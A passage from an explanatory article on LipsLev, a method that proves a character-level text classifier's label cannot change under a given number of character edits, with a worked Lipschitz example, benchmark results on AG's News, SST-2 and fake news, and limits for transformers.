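for every other text $S'$, where $d$ is the Levenshtein distance. Each edit can reduce the lead by at most $G$. The certified radius, the number of edits within which the answer provably can't change, is therefore

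$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{g(S)}{G} \right\rfloor,$$

using the class that gives the smallest result. The brackets mean rounding down.

LipsLev finds $G$ by computing a constant for each layer and multiplying these constants together. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives the general rule that the constant of several layers in a row is at most the product of their separate constants. The classifier here looks up an embedding for each character, applies convolutions, sums the results over all positions, and multiplies the total by the class weights.

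In the earlier toy example, the embeddings are (1, 0) for "a", (0, 1) for "d" and (2, 1) for "t". Replacing a character changes the sequence of embeddings by the distance between the old and new ones, which is at most 2, for "d" and "t". Inserting or deleting a character changes it by the length of that character's embedding, which is at most $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, for "t". The constant of this layer is the larger of the two maximums, 2.24.

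An edited character enters several windows of the convolution, so the next constant is the sum of the sizes of the filter's parts. Suppose these are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, which makes 0.6. If the difference between the two classes' weights has size 0.5, then

$$G = 0.5 \cdot 0.6 \cdot 2.24 \approx 0.67.$$

If the correct class leads by 1.5 on a text, the certified radius is 2, because $1.5 / 0.67 \approx 2.2$. After two edits the lead is still at least 0.16, but a third could reverse it. Since a swap has a Levenshtein distance of 2, the certificate also covers any single swap.

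LipsLev compares sequences of vectors by the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other, just as Levenshtein distance does with letters. Adding an "x" before "markets" therefore counts as inserting one vector, even though it shifts every later letter.

Ordinary training produces models with constants far too large for this to be useful. On SST-2, a model with 87.2% accuracy had a constant of 129, and LipsLev couldn't certify any of its answers. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore divide each layer's output by its constant during training, which keeps the overall constant at 1 or below. On AG's News, their most accurate model gave these results, as shares of all test stories:

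| | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on clean text | 74.80% | 74.80% |
| Still correct under Charmer | 62.20% | 46.47% |
| Still correct when every edit is tried | 62.07% | too slow |
| Proved correct by interval bounds | 29.10% | not possible |
| Proved correct by LipsLev | 38.80% | 13.93% |

LipsLev proves that 38.80% of the stories keep their correct label after any one edit, and 13.93% after any two. The exact figure for one edit is 62.07%, so for 23% of the stories, no single edit changes the correct label but LipsLev can't prove it. The product of the constants assumes that an edit has the greatest possible effect in every layer at once, which rarely happens. For two edits, the true figure is between 13.93% and 46.47%. LipsLev takes about a hundredth of a second per story, compared with 29 seconds for trying every possible single edit.

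The same table is good evidence that Charmer is a strong attack. With one edit, it came within 0.13 percentage points of the damage that an exhaustive search found. Testers can therefore put some trust in Charmer when a proof is impractical, at least for one edit on a small classifier.

LipsLev's guarantee comes with a large drop in accuracy. It labels 74.80% of clean stories correctly, compared with 91.73% for the ordinary CharCNN-LSTM, although its network is also much simpler, with only one convolutional layer. HotFlip's adversarially trained classifier also labels more clean stories correctly than LipsLev's, but nobody has proved anything about how it behaves under attack.

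Longer texts are easier to certify. On a set of fake-news articles, where the model classified about 98% of the clean texts correctly, LipsLev proved that 75.33% of the articles keep their correct label after any two edits. A similar share, 79.33%, kept it under the Charmer attack, though the test covered only 50 articles. On the much shorter SST-2 reviews, no model reached 2% at two edits. The network adds up evidence over all positions, so a long text can give one label a large lead, while the most that a single edit can reduce that lead stays the same.

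Randomised smoothing, an older approach, also covers insertions and deletions. It runs a model on many randomly altered copies of a text and uses the most common answer. Its guarantee holds only with high probability, and it needs many forward passes, whereas LipsLev needs one.

None of this yet gives LipsLev-style proofs for the transformers behind current language models. Editing one letter can change how a tokenizer splits a word, and LipsLev has no Lipschitz constant for that step. Standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, so dividing each layer by its constant doesn't work. Researchers have found ways around the attention problem for images, but Abad Rocamora and colleagues say these are hard to adapt to Levenshtein distance.
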